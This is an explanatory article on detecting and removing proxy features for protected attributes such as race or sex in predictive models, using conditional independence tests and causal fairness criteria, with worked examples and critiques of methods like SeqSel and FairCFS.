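# Removing proxies for a protected attribute with conditional independence tests

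## Why does information about a protected attribute survive when the attribute is deleted?

Lenders, employers and parole boards use statistical models to predict things about people, such as whether a borrower will repay or a released prisoner will reoffend. These models predict an *outcome* from *features*, which are recorded facts about a person such as income, postcode or years of schooling. Developers build them by running a learning algorithm over past cases with known features and outcomes. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the decision should not depend. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. An analyst can use conditional independence tests to check whether each feature is statistically linked to the protected attribute when chosen other variables are held fixed, and then drop the linked features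 as proxies.

Below, S is the protected attribute, X is a feature, Y is the true outcome, Ŷ is the model's prediction or the decision that follows from it, and Z is whatever variables the analyst holds fixed.

### Deleting the column

A simpler safeguard is to leave the protected attribute out of the data, which researchers call *fairness through unawareness*, or blindness. This ensures that the model never reads the attribute itself, and anyone can check it by looking at the list of features. But other columns may hold much the same information. The Adult dataset, a set of US census records often used in fairness research, has a column for each person's family relationship. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, tabulated it against sex. Of the 19,716 people with the value "Husband", the share who are male rounds to 100%; of the 2,331 with the value "Wife", 99.9% are female. If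 a developer deletes the sex column but keeps the relationship column, a model can still almost always infer these people's sex.

Few features match a protected attribute closely, but many weakly related ones can together predict it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. A whole browsing history predicts gender fairly well, even though one such visit is a poor guide. This is called *redundant encoding*. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, listed discrimination by redundant encoding among the abuses a definition of fairness should rule out, along with redlining, the practice of denying services to whole neighbourhoods. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality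 of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismissed unawareness, or ignoring the protected attribute, as ineffective for the same reason.

A learning algorithm can rely on proxies for a protected attribute without anyone intending it to. Training adjusts the algorithm's weights to reduce its errors on past cases. If group membership correlates with the outcome, for whatever historical reason, a feature that tracks membership helps predict the outcome, so it gets weight. Barocas and his co-authors imagine a start-up that predicts income from a person's genome. DNA has no obvious bearing on pay, but it encodes ancestry, which correlates with income in the United States, so the predictions would be more accurate than guessing. Removing a few genetic markers would do little to remove the information about ancestry, since the rest of the genome encodes it too.

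The attribute can reappear even when there is no outcome to predict. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, withheld age and income from survey and census data and then ran a self-organising map, an algorithm that places similar records close together. In the best case, position along one axis of the map correlated with the withheld attribute at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The other methods they tried reached 0.44 at most, which suggests that how clearly an attribute reappears depends a good deal on the algorithm.

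In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure how much information remains in a dataset by training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. They score it by the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that deleting the column achieved nothing. Scores can be low when someone has hand-picked a small set of roughly independent features, because the attribute may have no good proxy among them.

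### Three meanings of "proxy"

People who agree that proxies are a problem often mean different things by the word. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of the competing definitions, Tschantz (2022) compares "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending", which describes a correlation in the population, with "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race", which describes what a model does. Credit regulators have used another definition, and the legal definition is different again.

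In the broadest sense, a proxy is any feature that correlates with the protected attribute, so that the attribute can be partly reconstructed from it. Tschantz calls this *capacity*, which comes in degrees and depends on the population. A feature might show no link with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. For a hiring model trained for all these places, there is no single right answer about whether the feature is a proxy. The definition's breadth is also a weakness, because almost any interesting variable correlates at least slightly with race. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The result correlates with race, but it seems odd to say that a doctor who uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia is using a proxy for race.

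The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) addressed a narrower concern, that a feature might be included in a scoring model only because it substitutes for a demographic trait. Under this definition, a feature X is a proxy if it helps predict the outcome Y but stops helping once the protected attribute S is known. The Board's staff had an unusual dataset of 301,536 credit records linked to demographic data from the Social Security Administration. They built a scoring model, then refitted it on people of a single race and, separately, on people of a single age group. Everyone in a single group has the same value of S, so a pure proxy should lose nearly all its weight.

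Refitting the model on one race barely changed the scores, but refitting it on one age group lowered scores for younger people and recent immigrants and raised them for older people. The staff traced the shift to the length of a person's credit history. That feature also predicted repayment among people of the same age, so it was only partly a proxy for age. Sharma objects that under this definition, whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on the particular outcome being predicted, and that a feature with any predictive power of its own doesn't count, however closely it tracks the group. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which has patents pending on a different test, but the objection follows from the definition.

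A trained model may use a feature in place of the protected attribute. For example, it may rely on postcode because postcode tracks race, or because the developer withheld race and postcode was the closest substitute. One check is to train the model with and without the protected attribute and compare the weight on the suspect feature. If the weight is lower when the attribute is included, this suggests the feature was substituting for it. Tschantz points out that this check can mislead. When two variables predict the outcome equally well, ridge regression (a method that spreads weight over overlapping features) gives half the weight to each, so either one looks like a proxy for the other.

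Tschantz does not choose one definition, and concludes that the term covers several related concerns. Testing a feature against the protected attribute addresses the definition based on correlation. The test needs no trained model, and it does not show how a model will later use the feature.

### Independence and conditional independence

Two variables are *independent* when knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged: P(X | S) = P(X), where the bar reads "given". They are *conditionally independent* given Z when this holds among people who share the same value of Z:

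P(X | S, Z) = P(X | Z)

Once Z is known, in other words, S tells nothing more about X. The usual shorthand is X ⊥ S | Z.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In group A, 600 people have a high income, and in group B, 300 do. In both groups, 80% of people with a high income and 40% of people with a low income own a car.

| | Group A: people | Group A: car owners | Group B: people | Group B: car owners |
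|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 600 | 480 | 300 | 240 |
| Low income | 400 | 160 | 700 | 280 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 1,000 | 520 |

Overall, 64% of group A and 52% of group B own a car, so car ownership and group are dependent. If we know only that a person owns a car, guessing "group A" is right 55% of the time (640 of 1,160 owners), a little better than a coin toss. Within each income band, however, both groups own cars at the same rate. Two in three high-income people are in group A (600 of 900), and the proportion is the same among high-income car owners (480 of 720). Once we know that a person has a high income, learning that they own a car therefore doesn't change the probability that they are in group A.

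So car ownership fails an independence test against group when nothing is held fixed, and passes when income is held fixed. Both results are correct, because the first test measures whether car ownership is related to group overall, and the second measures whether it is related to group among people with the same income. Income itself still carries information about group, since high income is twice as common in group A as in group B.

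### Chains, forks and colliders

The table does not show why income accounts for the gap. Explaining that requires assumptions about causes. A *causal graph* is a diagram of these assumptions, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Most reasoning with these graphs uses three small patterns.

In a *chain*, S → Z → X, the protected attribute affects X through Z. The car example fits if group affects income, for example through pay discrimination, and income affects who buys a car. Holding income fixed blocks the path. If group also affected car ownership directly, perhaps because dealers refused credit to members of group B, the groups would still differ in car ownership within each income band.

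In a *fork*, S ← Z → X, Z is a common cause of S and X. For example, the country a person's parents came from influences both the person's ethnicity and the language spoken at home. If that is the only connection, language and ethnicity are correlated in the whole population but not among people whose parents came from the same country. In both chains and forks, the dependence between S and X disappears when Z is held fixed, so independence tests cannot distinguish a chain from a fork.

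The *collider*, S → Z ← X, behaves the opposite way. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 students and half of each group gets high marks, so that marks and group are independent. A college gives a bursary to every student with high marks and to every student in group B. The bursary holders are then 500 students from group A, all with high marks, and 1,000 from group B, half of them with high marks. A bursary holder with low marks must come from group B, so marks carry information about group among bursary holders, although they carry none among all students. Holding more variables fixed can therefore create a dependence as well as remove one.

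### What a test can get wrong

The counts in these examples are exact because they are made up. Real data are a sample, and a sample will usually show some gap between groups even when the population has none. An analyst uses a statistical test to judge whether the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The *null hypothesis* here is that X and S are independent given Z. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a dependence at least as strong as the one in the sample if the null hypothesis were true. When the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 0.05, the analyst rejects independence and treats the feature as a proxy.

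The analyst makes a *Type I error* by rejecting independence when it holds, and so removes a harmless feature. A *Type II error* is failing to reject independence when it is false, which keeps a proxy. The test's *power* is the probability that it detects a dependence that exists.

Whether a test detects a proxy depends heavily on sample size. For example, if 640 of 1,000 people in one group own cars and 520 of 1,000 in the other do, the standard test for comparing two proportions, without controlling for income, gives a p-value below one in a million. With 32 and 26 owners in groups of 50, the percentages are the same, but the p-value is about 0.22 and the feature stays in. If the true rates are 64% and 52%, the test on 50 people per group has a power of roughly 23%, so it misses the proxy about three times in four. The 0.05 threshold limits only the Type I error. The procedure does not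 limit the error of keeping a proxy, and a high p-value may mean only that there were too few people to detect a difference.

### Measures of fair decisions

Removing proxies is a means to fairer decisions, so one also needs a way to judge the decisions. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b)

Demographic parity is the same as requiring Ŷ and S to be independent. Hardt and colleagues criticize it for two reasons. First, a firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Second, if the groups differ in how often they repay loans, a predictor that approves exactly the people who will repay violates demographic parity.

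Their alternative, *equal opportunity*, compares only people with the good outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = b)

In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to.

The two measures can disagree about the same decisions. If a lender approves everyone in the table's population who owns a car, the approval rates are 64% and 52%. This breaks demographic parity, even though car ownership, the only feature the lender uses, is independent of group given income. If we also assume, unrealistically, that everyone with a high income would repay and nobody with a low income would, the lender approves 80% of those who would repay in each group, so equal opportunity holds. This calculation assumes that Y is recorded correctly. If the records wrongly mark more people in one group as defaulters, a fault known as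 *label bias*, a model can satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded data and still turn away people who would have repaid.

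## How do conditional independence tests decide which features to keep?

In the earlier example, the fairness of approving only car owners depends on whether income is an acceptable reason for the gap between the groups. SeqSel, a procedure that selects features with conditional independence tests, requires the developer to settle such questions first by listing the *admissible variables* (A), through which the protected attribute is allowed to influence the decision. SeqSel then looks for other features that can be added without letting the attribute influence the decision in any other way. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues designed it for developers who are adding columns from other databases to an existing dataset (*Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, 2022).

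### Causal fairness

In a well-known case from 1973, Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men who applied to its graduate programs and 34.6% of the women. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people, and within departments they had a slight advantage. Anyone who considers choice of department a fair reason for the gap is treating department as admissible.

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, built a definition of fairness on this idea, using interventions. An *intervention*, written do(A = a), sets a variable to a value from outside, whatever would normally have caused it. In a causal graph, this deletes every arrow into the variable. SeqSel aims at *causal fairness*, also called interventional fairness, which requires that for any two values s and s′ of the protected attribute and any value a of the admissible variables:

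P(Ŷ = y | do(S = s), do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(S = s′), do(A = a))

At Berkeley, this would mean that if someone assigned every applicant to a department, changing the applicants' sex would not change their chances.

Intervening on department differs from comparing people who chose the same department. Salimi and colleagues imagine a college that admits exactly the qualified applicants, who are half of the women and half of the men. With 100 applicants of each sex, their percentages mean that 50 women apply to department A, 40 of them qualified, along with ten men, all qualified. Department A therefore admits 80% of its female applicants and 100% of its male applicants, while department B, where the rest apply, admits 20% of the women and 44% of the men. Both departments appear to favour men, though neither considers sex. Department is a collider here, because sex and qualifications both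 affect where people apply. If someone sent all 200 applicants to department A, it would admit 50 women and 50 men, so the college is causally fair.

Salimi and his co-authors set a stricter standard than SeqSel. Their *justifiable fairness* requires the equation to hold for the admissible variables and for every larger set that contains them. Suppose no variable is admissible, one department takes only qualified men, another takes only qualified women, and both sexes apply equally to the two departments. Men and women then have the same overall chance of admission, which satisfies SeqSel's definition. The college fails the stricter one because their chances differ within each department.

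*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) gives a version without probabilities, in which a classifier passes if it can be written using only variables that no chain of arrows connects back to the protected attribute. The paper also discusses "resolving" variables, which play the same role as admissible ones. Checking this version directly requires a causal graph, which developers rarely have and SeqSel tries to do without.

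### The two phases

In phase one, SeqSel tests whether each candidate feature X is independent of S given some, possibly empty, subset of the admissible variables. It keeps the feature if the test finds no dependence for at least one subset. SeqSel tries subsets because conditioning on every admissible variable can create a dependence when one of them is a collider.

In phase two, SeqSel takes the features that failed and tests each one against the outcome instead:

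X ⊥ Y | A, C₁

Here C₁ stands for the features that phase one kept. SeqSel keeps any feature that passes and drops the rest.

Suppose a lender treats sex as protected and the type of loan as admissible. If the length of a loan depends only on its type, phase one keeps loan length, because men and women with the same type of loan have loans of similar length. Phase one also keeps the day of the week people apply, if it is unrelated to sex.

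The applicant's title, Mr or Ms, fails phase one because it reveals sex. If sex doesn't help predict repayment among people with the same type and length of loan, neither does title, so phase two keeps it. But in a population where women earn less and people with lower pay default more often, pay fails both phases. Title does too, because it reveals sex, which helps predict pay and therefore repayment.

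### Why the kept features should be safe

The proof for phase one splits the model's decision into two parts. Suppose the model uses only A and C₁. Then, summing over the possible values of C₁:

P(Ŷ | do(S), do(A)) = Σ P(Ŷ | C₁, do(S), do(A)) × P(C₁ | do(S), do(A))

The first factor does not depend on S, because the model uses only A and C₁. The second does not depend on S either, because the features in C₁ are independent of S given some of the admissible variables. Intervening on the remaining admissible variables cannot restore the dependence, since an intervention removes the arrows into them, so they can no longer be colliders. Changing S therefore does not change the decision's probabilities.

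Phase two relies on the added features not changing the model's predictions. A *Bayes-optimal* predictor bases its predictions on the true probability of the outcome given its features. If X is independent of Y given A and C₁, then P(Y | A, C₁, X) = P(Y | A, C₁), so adding X doesn't change the predictions, however much X reveals about S. The proof also assumes that the predictor stays the same under the imagined interventions.

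Both phases also require *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose members of group B earn less, which makes them less likely to own cars, but live further from public transport, which makes them more likely to own cars by the same amount. Car ownership would then be independent of group, and phase one would keep it. This is a mistake if income is admissible, because intervening to fix everyone's income would leave only the effect of transport, and a model that uses car ownership would treat the groups differently. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but a near-cancellation can leave a dependence too weak for a test to detect.

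### Safe features that the tests reject

SeqSel can also drop features that are causally fair. Suppose sex and wealth are unrelated, but both influence the type of loan people choose. Loan type and wealth both affect the amount borrowed. The amount is safe to use because sex affects it only through loan type, which is admissible. But it fails phase one because it depends on sex through loan type when nothing is held fixed. Holding loan type fixed doesn't remove the dependence, because loan type is a collider: fixing it makes sex and wealth dependent, and wealth affects the amount.

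If the amount also predicts repayment, SeqSel drops it. Galhotra and colleagues note that finding such features in general requires interventional data, which here would mean assigning loan types to people. They leave open whether some other set of tests could find them. In this example, another test could if the lender has recorded wealth, because the amount is independent of sex given wealth and loan type. SeqSel doesn't run that test because it only tries conditioning on sets of admissible variables.

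### Testing features in groups

SeqSel may need to test each feature against every subset of the admissible variables. Four admissible variables have 16 subsets, and each additional variable doubles that number. The number of tests also grows in proportion to the number of features, and more tests mean more false alarms.

GrpSel, a faster version, applies the same two criteria to whole groups of features. It first tests all the candidates together. If the group is independent of S given some subset of A, GrpSel keeps every feature in it. Otherwise it randomly splits the group in half and tests each half. It repeats this until each group passes or contains a single feature. With 1,024 features, one proxy and a single conditioning set, this takes 21 tests instead of 1,024. If all 1,024 were proxies, it would take 2,047, so grouping helps only when proxies are fairly rare.

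If a group of features is independent of S, each feature in it is too. The converse, that a group is independent of S if each of its features is, requires assuming faithfulness. Without that assumption, GrpSel and SeqSel could keep different features.

On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications, SeqSel ran 525 tests and GrpSel ran 81. On Adult, SeqSel ran 125 and GrpSel ran 23. The difference was much smaller on a set of US medical records with two admissible variables, where SeqSel ran 420 tests and GrpSel ran 390. In a simulation with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 harmless features, while GrpSel dropped fewer than five.

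### What the experiments found

Galhotra and colleagues tested both procedures on four public datasets, after adding new features built by combining the existing ones. They used a kernel-based independence test with a default threshold of 0.01 and trained logistic regression models on the selected features. To see how much influence of S remained, they estimated *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much S tells about another variable once Z is known:

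I(X; S | Z) = Σ P(x, s, z) log [ P(x, s | z) / ( P(x | z) P(s | z) ) ]

The sum runs over all values of X, S and Z. The result is zero when X and S are independent given Z, and positive otherwise. In the car example, with nothing held fixed, the gap between 64% and 52% ownership gives about 0.007 with natural logarithms, or 0.011 with base-2 logarithms. Values around 0.01 can therefore correspond to gaps that matter.

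| Dataset | Protected attribute | Admissible variables | Recorded outcome and S, given A | GrpSel model's predictions and S, given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Race | Arthritis diagnosis | 0.015 | 0.0 |
| Medical records | Race | Arthritis diagnosis, mental health | 0.014 | 0.0 |
| German Credit | Age | Account status | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Compas | Race | Prior convictions, age, severity of charge | 0.01 | 0.0 |
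| Adult | Sex | Working hours, occupation, age, education | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The authors conclude that the predictions were independent of S on every dataset. That seems too strong for Adult, where a third of the original value remained. The table also compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from selecting features. A model that gives everyone the same decision would also score zero.

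*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) gives another reason to treat estimates near zero with care. It compares candidate feature sets using the conditional mutual information between outcome and group, and cautions that a low rejection rate in simulations where the true value was zero does not establish conditional independence.

Galhotra and colleagues used the *absolute odds difference* as a second measure, which compares the groups' true positive and false positive rates. A model trained on all the features was the most accurate and had the largest difference. A model trained on only the admissible variables was fair but considerably less accurate. SeqSel and GrpSel were nearly as accurate as the first model and nearly as fair as the second.

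The other methods did less well. One trained a classifier to predict S and removed the features it relied on most, but this missed some proxies. Fair-PC, which first tries to learn the whole causal graph, gave less accurate models. Capuchin, the system by Salimi and colleagues, adds and deletes records instead of dropping features. It improved fairness, but less than SeqSel and GrpSel did.

On Compas, a set of records used to predict reoffending, the admissible variables themselves correlated with race, and this affected the fairness of the trained model. The conditional mutual information was still zero, because it measures only influence that bypasses the admissible variables. Galhotra and colleagues write that zero conditional mutual information implies causal fairness, which in turn implies group fairness. But causal fairness does not imply group fairness in general. For the lender that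 approves car owners, the conditional mutual information given income is zero, yet the lender breaks demographic parity. SeqSel cannot remove a disparity that comes through variables the developer has declared admissible.

No true causal graph was available for the real datasets, so the experiments also used data simulated from graphs with 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 variables. The procedures found every safe feature except one, which they missed because of a collider like the one in the loan example.

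They then changed how strongly S affected the outcome in the test data. The odds difference stayed at zero for both procedures but rose by up to 15% for methods that modify the training data. Other kinds of feature selection may be less robust. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tested deleting the protected attribute and three standard feature selection methods, but not SeqSel. The effect on fairness varied with the causal structure, and none of the four was robust to changes in the overall frequency of outcomes.

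### Phase-two features that affected predictions

The features that phase two keeps failed the test against S. The proof counts them as safe only because the model should not use them, which Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge depends on the predictor being optimal. But they found that several of these features had non-zero importance in the trained models. They regard this as useful, since the features can improve accuracy in practice.

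One likely reason is that logistic regression is not Bayes-optimal. It adds up weighted features, so it cannot fully represent, for example, a default risk that is high for both very small and very large loans. A feature that tracks the missing part of the pattern will get some weight, even if it would add nothing to a Bayes-optimal predictor.

Test errors are another possible reason. In every dataset, the recorded outcome appeared to depend on S even with the admissible variables held fixed. In that case, a feature linked to S should usually be linked to the outcome too, as the title Mr or Ms is when women earn less, so phase two should reject it. If it passes, either the link was too weak for the test to detect, and a proxy is kept, or phase one was wrong to reject the feature, which is harmless.

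A cautious developer could skip phase two and train only on A and C₁. An optimal predictor would be just as accurate, though a real model might lose some accuracy, but only what it gained from features without a working guarantee.

### Replacing the list of admissible variables

Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that SeqSel depends on a hand-written list of admissible variables. The same feature can pass with one admissible variable and fail with another, and they see no clear criterion for choosing between them. Their algorithm, FairCFS, finds a conditioning set from the data. It uses the *Markov blanket* of a variable, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once the values of the variables in the blanket are known, the remaining variables provide no further information about that variable.

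FairCFS first finds the Markov blankets of Y and S, and considers only the features in Y's blanket, since these are enough to predict Y. Of these, it keeps a feature outside S's blanket if the feature is independent of S given that blanket. It keeps a feature in both blankets if the feature is independent of S given some subset of the rest of S's blanket. This too relies on faithfulness, though *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) uses a weaker form of the assumption.

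Automating the choice has a serious drawback. Suppose race affects where people live, neighbourhood affects which school they attend, and school affects repayment:

race → neighbourhood → school → repayment

The Markov blanket of race is neighbourhood, and the Markov blanket of repayment is school. FairCFS keeps school because it is independent of race given neighbourhood. But school still carries information about race into the decision, and nobody has said that race may affect the decision through neighbourhood. With no admissible variables, SeqSel would drop school. In effect, FairCFS treats the immediate effects of the protected attribute as admissible when it tests other features.

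*Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to features that arrive one at a time. Its algorithm, FairSFS, tests each new feature for dependence on S given the features it has already linked to S. If the test finds no dependence and the feature helps predict the outcome, FairSFS keeps it. After each arrival, the algorithm rechecks the features linked to S in case it linked some by mistake.

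Both teams compared their algorithms with SeqSel. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression models and, after the slash, the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | SeqSel | FairCFS | FairSFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 69.8 / 7.2 | 69.8 / 1.2 | 69.6 / 1.2 |
| Compas | 63.0 / 10.4 | 57.2 / 3.5 | 57.2 / 1.8 |
| Credit card clients | 77.9 / 0.0 | 77.9 / 0.0 | 77.9 / 0.0 |
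| Student maths results | 82.1 / 9.5 | 91.9 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 14.5 |

The newer algorithms have smaller gaps on German Credit and Compas, but on Compas they lose about six points of accuracy. On the student data, which covers only 395 pupils, their gaps are larger than SeqSel's. Ling and colleagues attribute their weaker results on small datasets to unreliable independence tests. Ling is an author of both papers, and their scores for SeqSel in this table are identical, so the two papers are not independent comparisons.

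The credit card results are probably not a success, because the selection seems to have left too little information to tell clients apart. All three models have an accuracy of exactly 77.88% and no gap. A model that predicts "no default" for everyone would get the same accuracy, since 23,364 of the 30,000 clients did not default.

*Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of a proxy. Its method, SFCF, also handles features that arrive one at a time. SFCF removes the Markov blanket of S and other features that are related to S only through the blanket, so it would drop school in the example above. To recover some accuracy, it then looks for replacements among features it had set aside as redundant because a removed feature already provided the same information about the outcome.

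Zhang and his co-authors measured the largest gap in favourable predictions between groups with the same recorded outcome, and averaged it over five datasets. Compared with using every feature, deleting only S reduced this gap by 32%. SFCF reduced it by about 40% without replacements, and by 53% with replacements unrelated to S. Average accuracy with these replacements was 0.748, down from 0.792.

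Some datasets had poor results that the averages don't show. On one with 12 features, SFCF without replacements kept only one feature, and accuracy fell from 0.679 to 0.550. On another with 123 features, it kept two, and the gap rose from 0.421 with every feature to 0.455.

### Using complaints when nobody recorded S

All these methods need the protected attribute to test against it. *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021), from the same team as SeqSel, presents a version for data without the attribute. It relies on decisions that users or auditors have flagged as unfair, and assumes that the people in these cases belong to the same disadvantaged group.

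Suppose race affects both postcode and first name, but the data does not include race. Postcode and name will be correlated, and holding other recorded variables fixed will not remove the correlation. But if the flagged people are all of one race, the correlation disappears among them. When two features are dependent in the full data but independent among the flagged cases, the algorithm marks both as proxies.

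The features that auditors look at when they flag a case complicate this. If auditors consider both name and job title, flagging is a collider, and the two features may become dependent among flagged cases even if they are unrelated overall. The algorithm combines the results for all pairs to work out which features are proxies and which influenced the auditors. It leaves some features unclassified, and the developer has to drop these too for the guarantee to hold.

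On Adult and German Credit, the algorithm found 95% of the proxies, judged against causal graphs from earlier research. Its results were fair with more than 25 flagged cases and unstable with fewer. But the researchers created the flagged cases by randomly sampling members of the disadvantaged group who had received unfavourable decisions. Real complaints may come from several groups, or mostly from people who know how to complain, and the experiments did not test the method under those conditions.

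## Which variables belong in the conditioning set?

SeqSel takes its conditioning sets from a list written by a person, while FairCFS finds them in the data. The choice of conditioning set can reverse a result, as it did for car ownership, which passed only with income held fixed. So a report that a feature passed is hard to interpret unless it names the conditioning set.

### Four choices

The analyst can condition on nothing, on the admissible variables, on the recorded outcome, or on all the other features. Each choice corresponds to a criterion for fair decisions. If a model uses only features that are jointly independent of the protected attribute S given the conditioning set Z, its decisions are also independent of S given Z.

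| Held fixed | A feature fails if | Similar fairness criterion | Proxies that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It has any overall link to S | Demographic parity | Features whose links to S cancel out across the population |
| Admissible variables | It is linked to S among people with the same admissible values | Conditional demographic parity | Features linked to S through an admissible variable |
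| Recorded outcome | It is linked to S among people with the same outcome | Equalized odds | Features that repeat a bias in the recorded outcome |
| All other features | It adds information about S that the others lack | Fairness through unawareness | Duplicates of other features |

A test that conditions on nothing rules out income, postcode and most other facts about people's lives, whatever the reason for their link to the protected attribute. It can also miss a proxy. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes a website that shows an advertisement for a software job only to men with high coding scores and women with low ones. If half of each sex scores high, half of the men and half of the women see the advertisement, so seeing it is independent of sex. Conditioning on coding score reveals the dependence, because every high-scoring man sees the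 advertisement and no high-scoring woman does.

*Conditional demographic parity*, or conditional statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions among people with the same admissible values:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b, A)

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied a version of the test for prices to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. With risk and geography held fixed, all 34 charged $34 to $158 a year more in minority zip codes than in white ones. The data described zip codes rather than drivers, so they present this as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any insurer. The result also depends on which variables are treated as admissible, and some of the same prices might pass if more were included.

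*Equalized odds* extends equal opportunity to both outcomes, so people who would default must also have the same chance of a loan in each group. The matching test checks whether the feature is independent of S given Y. (SeqSel's second phase also uses Y, but tests the feature against it instead of conditioning on it.) A feature that copies the recorded outcome always passes, because it doesn't vary among people with the same outcome. Suppose managers have long preferred men to equally able women, and Y records whom they hired. A manager's rating that always matched the hiring decision would pass, and a model that used it would repeat the preference.

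Conditioning on all the other features gives the weakest test. For decisions, the test requires only that people with identical features have the same chance of a given decision, which is true of any model that doesn't use S as an input. The test also misses duplicated proxies when it is applied to features. If a dataset contains both postcode and a sales-district code for the same areas, neither adds information about race once the other is fixed, so both pass.

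### Who decides what is admissible

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) uses the term *explanatory attribute* for a feature that correlates with S and also gives objective information about the outcome. An analyst can measure both properties, but they aren't enough to show that a feature is a good explanation. In the Adult dataset, the relationship column, whose values include husband and wife, could well have both. The paper considers it a poor explanation for a pay gap because it is so close in meaning to sex, while different working hours may be a good one. It leaves the choice of explanatory attributes to the law or to experts in the field.

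*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) defines a *resolving variable* as one that S influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". A feature shows *unresolved discrimination* if it is not itself resolving and a chain of arrows leads to it from S without passing through a resolving variable. If ethnicity and the language spoken at home are connected only because parents' country of origin influences both, language shows no unresolved discrimination, even with no resolving variables, because no chain leads to it from ethnicity. It would still fail an independence test with nothing held fixed.

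Kilbertus and his co-authors also prove that, even after someone has named the resolving variables, no criterion computed from the data alone can always determine whether an optimal predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two causal graphs that can produce the same data, one with such discrimination and one without. The proof requires a violation of faithfulness, so it doesn't contradict SeqSel's guarantee. But they argue that such violations arise naturally when people design predictors, because a designer may deliberately make two effects cancel. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes the choice of resolving variables as a deliberate judgement call by modellers and stakeholders.

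Sometimes a legislature has already decided which variables belong in the conditioning set. As Dutta and colleagues note, the US Equal Pay Act exempts pay differences between the sexes that seniority or merit can explain. Employment law also lets an employer defend a requirement that the business needs, such as a weightlifting test for firefighters who may have to carry people out of a building. For most columns in a lender's database, no statute answers the question, so the developer has to decide.

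### A long list or a short one

Žliobaitė and colleagues argue for a large conditioning set, because a model that must ignore every explanation for a gap will discriminate in reverse. They report that women in the Adult data worked 36.4 hours a week on average and earned $10,900 a year, while men worked 42.4 hours and earned $30,400. If a model assigned both sexes the same average pay, men would get less than women who worked the same hours.

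The same figures show that an acceptable explanation may cover only a small part of a gap. If pay were proportional to hours, women would earn about $26,100 on average, based on the men's average. Hours would then account for about $4,300 of the $19,500 gap.

To measure the explained part of a gap, the three researchers use a fictitious university with two programmes:

| | Medicine: women | Medicine: men | Computer science: women | Computer science: men |
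|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Acceptance rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

Overall, the university accepts 19% of women and 41% of men, a gap of 22 percentage points. To find how much of this comes from the choice of programme (e), they first average the men's and women's acceptance rates within each programme. This gives P*, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explained part is then:

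Σ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × P*(accepted | e) = (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.2 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.12

Choice of programme explains 12 points, and the other 10 are what the researchers call bad discrimination. If they had used each programme's overall acceptance rate, 17% and 43%, the explained part would have risen to 15.6 points. Medicine's overall rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the university treats worse, so this method would count some of the discrimination as explained.

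The first reason for a strict list is the 12 points. If schools had steered girls away from computing, women's preference for medicine would result partly from unequal treatment, and an analyst who held programme fixed would miss that treatment. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two default positions. A sceptic objects to every path from S to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. What they call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a variable marked as a proxy. They acknowledge that ruling out all but a few features can be too restrictive.

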